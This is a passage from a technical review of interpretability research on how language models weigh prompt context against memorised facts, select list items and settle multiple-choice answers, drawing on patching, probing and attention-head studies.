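Li and colleagues chose the heads using only prompts about capitals, yet the heads also worked on prompts about authors, athletes and companies. So although many heads change roles, a few appear to be fairly consistent. The heads were selected for consistency across types of conflict but not across subjects, which makes the transfer more convincing.

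### Reading the question, copying and recalling

A model must also interpret the question before it can use either source. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Kahardipraja and colleagues used a method that traces an answer's logit backwards through the network and assigns each head a share of the credit. They classified heads with more credit when the model answered from a false passage than when it answered without one as in-context heads, and those at the opposite extreme as parametric heads. They then used the tokens that received the credit to divide the in-context heads into task heads, which draw mainly on the question, and retrieval heads, which draw on the answer in the passage. In Llama, credit for the question peaked in the middle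 layers, and credit for the answer in the passage peaked later.

This distinction helps explain why removing in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no passage. Some of those heads were reading the question, which the model needs to do whether it answers from a passage or from memory.

Three interventions tested the roles on short biographies:

- **Task heads.** The researchers saved these heads' outputs from a question such as where someone was born. They inserted them at the last token of another person's biography, which had no question after it, and at each token the model then generated. The model answered the missing question about the new person.
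- **Parametric heads.** They saved outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. The model sometimes gave the first person's details.
- **Retrieval heads.** They hid the title of a poem in a biography and increased these heads' attention to it from the last token onwards. The model copied the title.

The table shows how often this worked, as a recall score in per cent. Parentheses give the result for random heads.

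| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The first row is more evidence that the last token can carry a task, in this case one given by a question instead of demonstrations. The low scores for parametric heads are consistent with the difficulty Yu and colleagues had in strengthening memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues leave open how these heads interact with MLPs.

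When a passage contradicted the model's memory, removing in-context heads made the model give more memorised answers, and removing parametric heads made it follow the passage more. This reproduces Jin and colleagues' basic result with a different method and newer models. But Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only positive credit, so their map would miss heads that help one answer by suppressing the other. They mention several inhibitory heads, as well as heads that don't specialise in either source.

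A trained probe could also tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, with an area under the ROC curve of 94–98%, where 50% is chance. The probe uses how strongly each retrieval head promotes the word in question, so it detects which heads contributed to the answer. Its success isn't evidence that a separate signal selected the source.

### Words promoted because they are in the prompt

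Some of London's support may come from its mere presence in the prompt, regardless of any connection to Poland. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models raise the logit of almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Unlike induction, it doesn't require the text before the word to recur. The effect still depends partly on meaning, since false statements produce a stronger effect than true ones.

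In one test, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany was Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the model's memory of Nigeria, but *Berlin* and *Moscow* became the second and fourth most likely words in Llama 3.1 8B.

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads behind this by training an on-off setting for each of the 1,024 heads, all at the same time. The training rewarded a large gap between the correct word and the distracting one, and penalized selecting heads that contributed little to that gap. For capitals, the search selected 36 heads. Switching them off moved *Berlin* and *Moscow* down to 53rd and 68th place.

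Across the full capitals test set, the distracting word's logit was 8.8 without context and 13.0 with it. With the 36 heads off, the logit was 7.9 without context and 8.0 with context. The heads therefore have little effect on the word's logit unless the word appears in the prompt. Removing them had only a small effect on most other abilities the researchers tested.

The number of selected heads ranged from 30 to 110 across 15 kinds of fact, and the sets differed. Niu and colleagues argue that this is incompatible with the fixed, model-wide roles that Jin and colleagues proposed, but the conflict is probably less severe. The sets overlapped to some extent, and a search for the smallest useful set can pick different heads from a redundant group for each kind of fact. Jin and colleagues' heads also transferred from capitals to languages, though less well in some models than others.

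Entrainment often changes the scores without changing the answer. In the capitals test, the correct word ranked first on average even with the distracting context. Other irrelevant text can be more harmful. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study of six models in which an unrelated passage caused the models, in over 60% of cases, to stop giving an answer they had gotten right without it.

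### What a sum would look like

In the simplest account, every head adds to the score of *London* or *Warsaw*, and the model outputs the one with the higher total. Li and colleagues built a small transformer that works this way, with two layers and one head in each. The second head can either attend to a country and recall its capital or attend to a word in the prompt and copy it.

In the Poland prompt, let $C_1$ be the last token's match score with *London* and $C_2$ its match score with *Poland*. Let $C_3$ be how strongly the head copies *London*, and $C_4$ how strongly it turns *Poland* into *Warsaw*. The contributions are then

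$$\text{London: } \frac{e^{C_1} C_3}{Z}, \qquad \text{Warsaw: } \frac{e^{C_2} C_4}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the softmax total. Since both share the same $Z$, the model answers *London* if $e^{C_1}C_3$ is larger and *Warsaw* if $e^{C_2}C_4$ is. For example, with $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, London gets 7.4 and Warsaw 5.4, before division by $Z$. Nothing in this model represents a choice of source.

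The same model shows why removing heads can backfire. The second head needs the first to find the word to copy. Once the first head is gone, the second only recalls facts. A researcher who classified both as context heads in the original run and removed them would also delete the memorised answer.

But a switch could still control this sum by changing the size of the contributions. If a signal in the last token's state changed the token's query so that $C_1$ fell from 2 to 1, London's contribution would fall to 2.7 and Warsaw would win. Finding a switch therefore requires looking for a signal that is present before the answers arrive and changes which answer the later layers bring in.

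### A direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) reported such a signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts that contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. Two prompts could therefore differ only in the instruction and have the same two possible answers.

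Minder and colleagues patched attention outputs at the last token from one prompt into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they decoded the last token's state layer by layer, the in-context answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers had evidently brought in the instruction's effect before the answer itself. Neither answer could be patched in successfully without layer 24. They therefore suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the signal from the earlier layers.

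Next, they looked for one direction in the last token's state at layer 16 that carried this signal. If $u$ is a vector of length one along that direction, the intervention is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

which removes the state's current value along $u$ and replaces it with $c$. They trained $u$ so that exchanging its value between paired prompts would exchange their answers. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set $c$ to 6 for context or −6 for memory.

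Pair accuracy counts a question only if the model gives the right answer under both settings, so a model that always follows the context scores zero. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the direction and 95% with written instructions. The ordinary Instruct model, which had no fine-tuning on this task, scored 73% with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

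This is much closer to a switch than anything in the head-removal studies. It meets the main test from the first section, because changing the last token's state determines which source the model uses while the earlier tokens stay the same. The effect can't come from a large contribution to one particular answer, since the same two values of $c$ work for questions with different answers.

The direction may depend on training to follow instructions. In the base version of Llama, it scored 0% without examples but worked well when the prompt contained ten demonstrations of the task. Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that older models lack a mechanism for switching between the prompt and memory when instructed. When they told GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, memorised answers about capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

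### Is the last token too late?

Minder and colleagues patched only the last token, so they couldn't compare it with earlier positions. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) made that comparison in *To Copy or Not to Copy* and reached a less favourable conclusion about the last token.

The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's states after an irrelevant sentence and after a relevant but false one. Adding this vector should make the model treat the context as irrelevant, and subtracting it should make the model copy from the context. Subtracting it worked when applied at the false answer, the subject or the last token. Adding it restored memorised answers only at the false answer's tokens, where it required ten times the strength and made the text less fluent. Adding the vector at the most effective layer brought Gemma 2 2B to 66% correct on one set of questions,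 but OLMo-2 1B to only 25%.

Adding the vector at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the memorised answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that intervening there is too late, because the conflict has already been settled in favour of the context.

Minder and colleagues' success at the last token shows that this can't be true in general. They trained their direction to swap the answers, whereas Farahani and colleagues used a difference of averages, which may include much else. Farahani and colleagues also told their models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, which would make the remembered answer harder to restore. Their result is still good evidence that one can block the false answer at its source, much as the input gate did in Traylor and colleagues' working-memory model.

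### Does an ordinary conflict use the switch?

Most prompts contain no instruction about which source to trust. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models and found that the balance between memorised answers and answers from the prompt is unstable without such an instruction. Rewording "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

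Unrelated text had large effects too. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models. A coherent passage supporting the false answer made that answer more likely in all 31 models.

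In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly at the last token only in the second half of the network. That timing is consistent with both a late sum and an earlier switch that controls which answer the later layers load.

The sum has more direct support in ordinary conflicts. Suppressing *Google* let the true answer win more often in GPT-2, and removing heads from one side shifted the outcome in many models. The strongest evidence for the switch comes from prompts with explicit instructions or from values that researchers set by hand. Minder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between how well a model followed the instructions and how far apart the instructions moved its state along the direction, but this is weak evidence about prompts without instructions.

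Fouilhé and colleagues' two wordings could be used to test this. If an ordinary conflict uses the switch, the value along Minder and colleagues' direction should change with the wording, and holding that value constant should remove most of the difference in answers. If the difference remains, the wording must be changing the contributions through another mechanism.

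## Is an item in a list chosen at the last token or earlier?

When the question comes after the list, attention heads at the last token pick out the item that fits. When the question comes first, the model mostly marks the fitting item while reading the list, and the last token retrieves whichever item is marked.

### Putting one prompt's question to another prompt's text

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied tasks that combine a text with a request, such as a short story followed by a question about its setting. They built 15 of these tasks in six domains, including translation, Python code and factual recall. They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

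The main intervention patches the last token's state, at one layer, from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story about Christopher in Valencia, and the second asks for the main character's name in a story about Michael in Cusco. If the patch has no effect, the model still outputs *Michael* on the second prompt. If the patch carries over a finished answer, the model outputs *Valencia*. If it carries over only the question, the model outputs *Cusco*.

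In Pythia-2.8B, the result depended on which layer was patched. Patching before layer 13 left the second prompt's answer unchanged, and patching after layer 27 usually replaced it with the first prompt's answer. When patched at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question from the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

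The analysis covered the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model got more than 70% of prompts right. In 98 of them, request-patching gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to a right answer. The main exception was copying patterns of random letters, where request-patching failed in large models. In Llama 2 70B, the effect was strongest between layers 39 and 43 for every task.

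So by the middle layers the last token's state contains the question, and the later layers use it to retrieve an answer from the text. In Pythia-2.8B, request-patching went from never working at layer 14 to always working at layer 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that most of the interpreting happens at the question's own tokens, before attention copies the result to the last token.

The last token's state can also override misleading text. When the researchers inserted seven copies of a Russian sentence that named a false city, Pythia-12B's accuracy on questions about the story's city fell to 15.5%. Patching in the last token's state from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%.

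Redirecting attention accounts for only part of the effect of request-patching. In one test on Pythia-2.8B, the combined answer got an average probability of 0.69 after request-patching. When the researchers instead gave every head the attention pattern over the text that it would have with the new question, the probability was 0.14. They speculate that late MLPs, which can still use the original question, lower the probability of the combined answer.

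They also found no fixed set of heads that retrieves the city in this model. Some heads copied the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco. Larger models, however, seem to reuse the same heads for questions about lists.

### Moving a query from fruit to vehicles

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched only the queries of attention heads, mostly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first section mentioned their basic test, which works like this:

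1. Run the model on the list "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance", followed by a request to find the fruit. Save one head's query at the last token, a colon.
2. Run the model on "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone", followed by a request to find the vehicle. The head attends to *Scooter*.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the head's query with the saved one. The head now attends to *Peach*.

Patching one head is often too weak to change the model's answer, because other heads still follow the original question and self-repair can offset the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained an on-off setting $m$ for every head in the model, so that each head's query became

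$$q = m\,q_{\text{saved}} + (1-m)\,q_{\text{own}}$$

The training raised the logit of the target, here *Peach*, lowered the average logit of the other items, and penalised switching on many heads. It selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. The search did not use attention patterns, but together the selected heads attend from the last token to the items that meet the condition. The researchers call them filter heads.

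To test the heads, they patched all 79 queries at once in new pairs of prompts. The causality score is the share of pairs in which the target then gets a higher probability than any other item in the list. The target is never the right answer to either prompt, so copying over a finished answer would not count as a success. The table shows the scores for several kinds of condition, although the search for the heads used only kinds of object.

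| Condition | Example | Causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Is a fruit | 0.863 |
| Profession | Is an actor | 0.836 |
| Location of a landmark | Is in Peru | 0.576 |
| Nationality | Is from China | 0.504 |
| Rhyme | Rhymes with "glue" | 0.041 |

The heads therefore handle conditions about meaning but not about sound. Their attention patterns also broke down on counting letters and on alphabetical order.

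For these scores, the researchers patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model might start filtering at "Answer" and pass the result to the colon. Patching only the colon still gave a score of 0.819 for kinds of object, so the last token's queries account for nearly all of the effect.

Filter heads also appeared in three other models. For kinds of object, the score was 0.826 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.856 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.824 in Gemma-2 27B. In Gemma-2 27B, a query saved from an English prompt worked about as well in Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with scores of 0.78 to 0.85.

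### Does the query contain a condition or an answer?

A saved query might work by encoding *Cherry* rather than the condition "is a fruit", because cherries and peaches are similar enough that it would still match *Peach* better than *Watch*. To check this, Sen Sharma and colleagues saved queries from prompts in which no item met the condition, so there was no right answer to encode, and the score was still 0.80.

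In a second test, the researchers patched the queries and then swapped the filter heads' keys between the target and an item that met neither prompt's condition (*Peach* and *Watch* in the example). The model then favoured the item that had received the target's keys in 78% of cases. The query therefore specifies what to look for, and the keys carry each item's properties. Gao and Gao found a similar division in few-shot prompts, where the label's key holds the class that the last token's query has to match.

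Adding the query for "is a fruit" to the query for "is a vehicle" made the model pick the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

The queries appear to carry some information about the answer's position as well as the condition, though. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the first prompt's answer. Averaging queries over versions of the first prompt with the answer in different positions raised the scores by 7 to 10 points, and the main results include this correction. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise distinguishes retrieving an item by the position of its group from retrieving it by the group's content.

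It is less clear what the filter heads write. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from one prompt into another that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the logit of the first prompt's answer, but also the logit of the item that had taken the answer's position in the second prompt. The heads may write both the item and its position, or the earlier filter heads may write the condition and the later ones apply it.

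### What breaks without the filter heads?

The researchers ablated the heads by letting them attend from the last token only to the first position in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent on prompts that the intact model answered correctly. Each row uses the heads that the search found for that task.

| Task | Heads removed | Without filter heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
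| Name the item that fits | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Give the letter of the item that fits | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| State whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Removing the heads nearly destroys the model's ability to pick out an item. Removing the function-vector heads instead left 88.3% accuracy on the first task. The two sets have only 7 of 79 heads in common.

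Counting and checking for presence barely get worse. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully rely on filter heads for these tasks. The last token may still play a part in them, because the search may have missed the heads that matter. For checking presence, patching the selected heads' queries rarely transferred the condition, even between two prompts of the same type. A model could also count or check items at the words of the question, which come after the list, and use the last token only to output the result.

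### When the question comes first

Llama-3.3-70B outputs the right item 99.3% of the time whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first, patching the filter heads' queries almost never changes the answer. The table shows the causality scores from repeating the experiment on Gemma-2 27B.

| Where the query was saved | Inserted with question after the list | Inserted with question before the list |
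|---|---|---|
| Question after the list | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question before the list | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The proposed explanation relies on a distinction from programming between lazy evaluation, which computes a result only when something needs it, and eager evaluation, which computes it as soon as possible. If the prompt begins with "Which one is a fruit?", the tokens of *Peach* can attend to the question, so the model can check the condition there and store the result in the item's state as what Sen Sharma and colleagues call a flag. The causal mask makes such a flag impossible when the question comes after the list.

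They first tried to remove the flags by replacing the states of every item, at all layers, with states of the same words in text that set no condition. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last. The small drop with the question last shows that the replacement does little damage. It also suggests that, before it has seen the question, the model represents each item in much the same way whatever text surrounds it.

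Given the 46.1%, the answer could also have another source. Filter heads could provide the answer, since the replaced states still contain the items' meanings. The commas between items could also contain their own flags, because each comma follows both the question and an item.

### Planting a flag on the wrong item

A stronger test gives the flag to an item that nobody asked for. Take the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife", with a question before it asking for the vehicle:

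1. Replace the states of *Monkey*, at all layers, with its states from a prompt that asked for an animal. *Monkey* now carries a flag saying that it matched.
2. Replace the states of every other item with states from prompts whose questions it did not match. For instance, the states of *Watch* could come from a prompt that asked for furniture. *Truck* loses its flag in this step.
3. At one layer, replace the states of the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asked for the fruit in the same list.

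When the third step was done at an early layer, the model consistently chose *Monkey*. At a late layer it chose *Peach*, because the patched states already contained the other run's answer. When the questions came after the list, inserting the flag had almost no effect.

If the last token compared the question with the meanings of the items, it should have favoured *Truck* or *Peach*, since a monkey is neither a vehicle nor a fruit. General disruption can't explain the result either, because it would not favour *Monkey* over *Watch* or *Knife*. *Monkey* got its flag for being an animal but won when the prompt asked for a vehicle, so the flag seems to record that an item matched, not which condition it met.

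Moving the mark changed the answer, while changing the last token's queries mostly did not. This is close to the result described in the first section as evidence against selection. The last token still has to find the marked item and copy it, but the comparison that determines the answer has already happened.

### Two routes in parallel

The filter heads still work when the question comes first. In Gemma-2 27B, queries saved from question-last prompts redirected the answer in 41% of question-first prompts, even though the original answers may already have been flagged. Queries saved from question-first prompts also redirected the answer in 19% of question-last prompts, so they must contain some of the condition.

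Sen Sharma and colleagues saw the same competition when they patched the full states of the last two tokens in Llama-3.3-70B. In the middle layers, this raised the score of the item that fitted the other prompt's question, whether the question came before or after the list. When the question came last, that item won about 70% of the time at the best layers. When the question came first, its average score never exceeded the original answer's. Both routes are therefore active, and the model usually relies on the flags when they are available.

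The request-patching results only partly fit this account. Variengien and Winsor took the last token's state from a prompt with the question before the story and inserted it into a prompt with the question after it. This worked, as expected if the state still carries the question. But request-patching also worked on a task in which every prompt put the question first, where flags should have preserved the original answer.

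The results may differ because Variengien and Winsor tested older models, mostly base versions. The texts may also explain the difference. A story's city and its main character have different roles, which a model could represent without being given the question, so flagging the answer would save less work. Planting flags in the stories would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What could the model know while reading the items?

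A prompt can also reveal part of the question in advance. Sen Sharma and colleagues put "Recall the nationality of these people" before a list of names, but asked only afterwards who was from China. This raised the causality score for nationality from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar prefix raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670. The names could not carry a flag for "is from China", because that condition came later. But the model could make nationality easier to find in their keys, and the last token then applied the condition.

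Putting the question before a word doesn't always change how a model represents that word. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to recover facts about a word's spelling. Placing the question first changed the word's representation no more than an arbitrary prefix did. From the word's own tokens, the probes could recover little about its length beyond what its set of letters revealed. They did much better at the last token, after a question about length. The questions were about single words, not lists, and the probes don't show what information the model uses. Still, the results suggest that early evaluation may be mostly limited to conditions about meaning, as the filter heads are.

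Models that process images show a similar reversal, but with a cost. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues compared prompts with the question before and after an image, which the model receives as hundreds of tokens. A question placed first changed the states of the image tokens, often towards concepts in the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers then blocked the last token's attention to either the question or the image:

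| Attention blocked | Change in accuracy, question first | Change in accuracy, question last |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| To the image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |

The last token relied on the image tokens when the question came before the image, much as it relies on flagged items in a list. When the question came after the image, the last token didn't need to attend to the image tokens directly, presumably because the question tokens had already attended to them. Selection can therefore also happen at the question tokens, before the last token.

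But putting the question first lowered accuracy in four of the five models tested. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. The question evidently influenced the image tokens but left no answer there that the last token could reliably use.

Late evaluation also has drawbacks. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examines prompts that list possible answers before the passage needed to choose between them. Models did worse with this order, and the gap grew with the length of the passage. The last token can attend to both the options and the passage, but the options' states contain nothing from the passage, and comparing the two at the end doesn't fully make up for this.

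Few-shot prompts always put the query after the demonstrations, so their labels can't carry flags, and the model has to choose between them late.

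## When is the answer to a multiple-choice question decided?

Multiple-choice prompts usually put the question before the options, so a model can mark the right option while reading it, as it does with items in a list. But the expected output is the option's letter, not its text, so the model has to choose an option and then name its letter.

```
This object is black. What color is this object?
(A) white
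(B) grey
(C) black
(D) brown
Answer: (
```

Shuffling the letters while keeping the options in order can test whether a model's internal state encodes the chosen option's position or its letter. Suppose the third option is correct. If the letters run D, C, A, B instead of A, B, C, D, the third option is still correct, but its letter changes from C to A. A state that encodes the letter should therefore change, while one that encodes the position should not. Experiments of this kind suggest that models evaluate the options at earlier tokens and work out the letter at the last one.

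A model can also identify an answer by its text without being able to identify it by its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options. The 7-billion-parameter model got 32% right when scored on the probabilities of the options' texts, but only 26% when scored on those of the letters, where guessing gives 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model got 65% by text and 68% by letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that Olmo 7B learned to choose the correct letter abruptly. Its accuracy on colour questions like the one above rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

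### Heads that find the right letter

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component of the larger Chinchilla model added directly to the correct letter's logit. Thirty-two attention heads and 13 MLPs made 80% of the positive contributions. The most informative of these were the correct-letter heads, which attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it.

A letter comes before its option's text, so its state can't record that the option is right. It could still record whether an earlier option was right. To find out where the heads get their information, Lieberum and colleagues wrote each query and key as an average plus a deviation:

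$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

The terms with $\bar k$ are the same for all four letters. The term $\bar q \cdot \delta_k$, which would favour the right letter if the letters' own states showed which one was right, carried almost no information about the answer. That information was in $\delta_q \cdot \delta_k$. The keys therefore identify the four letters, and the last token's query specifies which one to copy. The heads worked as well as before with only three dimensions of the queries and keys.

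The query depends on other heads at the last token, called content gatherers, which attend to the end of the right option's text. The most prominent one, in layer 24 of 80, had little direct effect on the letters' logits but a large total effect. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that content gatherers might find the right option by comparing all four with the question, but they would also attend to it if the model had already marked it as correct.

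Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the query encodes something like "third item in the list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The query therefore seems to encode partly a position and partly the familiar letters.

### Position first, then letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to find the layers where the answer reaches the last token. They took two versions of a question with the right option in different places, then copied the last token's state from the model's run on one version into its run on the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layers before 24 had little or no effect, while copying it at layer 24 or later switched the answer. A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible.

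The letter itself appeared later. When the researchers converted the last token's states into word scores, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 put it ahead of the other letters, whereas the MLPs raised all four about equally. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed noticeably.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 brings in the option's position and layer 29 brings in the symbol at that position. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first favoured A, B, C or D, none of which was in the prompt, and switched to the prompt's letters at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. The researchers also patched between a version with letters and a version with digits, keeping the right option in the same place, and this time layer 29 was decisive.

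Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this order more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They paired prompts that differed in both the position of the right option and the letters used as labels. For example, the right option might be third in a prompt with the letters A to D, and first in a prompt with the letters Q, Z, R and X. After a patch from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer A if the patch carries a position and Q if it carries a letter.

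The researchers trained a projection to find 16 dimensions that carried only the position. At the best layer, patching these dimensions gave the predicted letter in 93% of cases in Gemma-2, 91% in Llama-3.1 and 100% in Qwen-2.5. On science questions, the figures were 88% for Gemma-2 and 84% for Llama-3.1. These averages include easier pairs in which only the position or only the letters changed.

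In Gemma-2, the right option's position appeared in the middle layers at that option's letter, and in later layers at the last token. The model can't have stored its choice at the letter, except perhaps at D, by elimination, because the causal mask prevents the letter from using the option text that follows it. The patch more likely changed which place in the list that letter seemed to occupy.

A sudden change in the letters' scores may therefore not show when the model chose. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tracked how the last token's state ranked the four letters. In each model, the final answer jumped to the top at nearly the same layer on all four datasets. This was usually layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral 7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite 3.3 2B. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Qwen's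 accuracy was 26% before that layer and 87% afterwards.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret this as the layer where the model commits to an answer. But they scored only the letters, and in Olmo the position was already present before the letter. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a related problem in models that reason in writing, where a readout of the answer tracked whichever candidate the model was about to write.

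### Reading the winner before the answer position

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the last token, so it can't show where the model chose its answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examined earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 school science questions.

A probe was trained on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. It became more accurate through the middle layers and stayed accurate in the late ones. Without retraining, it also ranked the right option first on every colour question from layer 12 of 28 onward in Llama and layer 20 of 36 onward in Qwen.

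Another probe had to identify the winner among all four options from a single token after the list. It was already accurate in the intermediate layers at the line break after the last option, but at the tokens of "Answer: (" it was weak until the later layers, where it improved sharply. The model therefore had enough information to identify the winner before it reached the last token.

In the training prompts, the third option was always C, so the probe could have been reading either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, kept the options in order and scored the same probe against two targets:

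- **The new letter.** At the line break, accuracy collapsed in every layer. At the answer tokens, it rose late and came close to 100%.
- **The option's position.** At the line break, accuracy stayed high in the middle layers. At the answer tokens, it collapsed in the late layers.

The state after the list therefore encodes which option the model chose, and the last token's late state encodes the letter. This is the clearest evidence that the model chooses an option and names its letter at different tokens, although a probe doesn't show that the model uses the encoded information.

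Wong and colleagues also looked at the main directions in which the letters' own states varied. The states grouped by the letters' place in the list and, within each group, by whether the preceding option was right. After a shuffle, the grouping in Llama still mostly followed the order of the options. In Qwen it changed substantially, which suggests that alphabetical order also matters in that model. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads had shown a similar mixture.

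### Does the model use these signals?

To test this, Wong and colleagues patched the model's state at the line breaks after the options. They altered each prompt by swapping either the letters or the texts of the correct option and one other. In the altered run, they then restored either the whole state from the original run or only its value along the direction that the first probe had learned. They tried matching options between the two prompts by text and by letter. For each patch, they measured faithfulness, here the share of the drop in the original letter's logit that the patch reversed.

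| Patch | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the signal is tied to the letter, but a simple mark meaning "this option is right" would give the same result. Suppose the altered prompt has *(B) black* and *(C) grey*, so the answer changes from C to B. Matching by letter copies the mark from black, which was C in the original, to grey, which is C now, so the model should favour C. Matching by text copies the mark from black to black, so nothing should change.

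On this reading, moving a mark to the wrong option makes the model favour that option's letter. Sen Sharma and colleagues got a similar result when they flagged the wrong item in a list. This is good causal evidence that the model evaluates options before the last token, though the effect was much weaker in Qwen than in Llama. The measure also covers only one letter's logit, so it doesn't show how often the answer changed.

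The patching gives less support to the four-way probe. When Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the state that this probe reads, the patch had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at "Answer", and a large effect only at the final bracket. They conclude that the earlier signal doesn't control the answer by itself. An early choice is still possible, because the patch left the marks on the individual options in place, and later tokens could have used them to find the winner again. The large effect at the bracket is also partly due to the architecture.

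### Compression and comparison across layers

A choice happens at some token and in some layer. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, concentrated on the layers, using a measure that covers the whole prompt. Let $\tilde H$ be a matrix whose rows are the states of the prompt's $T$ tokens at one layer, with the average state subtracted, and let $D$ be the length of each state. The token covariance map and its effective rank are

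$$C = \frac{1}{D}\tilde H \tilde H^\top, \qquad \text{erank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Each entry of $C$ measures how similarly two tokens differ from the average. The effective rank is 1 if a single pattern accounts for all the variation, and 4 if four patterns account for it equally.

Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, the effective rank fell and then rose. In the later layers, the map showed more structure linking the options to one another and to the rest of the prompt. When Eliasof replaced the options with placeholders of about the same length, the compression remained but the later structure weakened. Eliasof therefore describes the models as compressing the prompt and then comparing the options.

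The ability to pick the right answer also came late. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy peaked about 74% of the way through the layers, while the effective rank reached its minimum at about 11%. Accuracy was based on scoring each option by the probability of its text where it appeared in the prompt. The first option's score therefore couldn't depend on the options after it, so this measure is a poor guide to when the model compares them.

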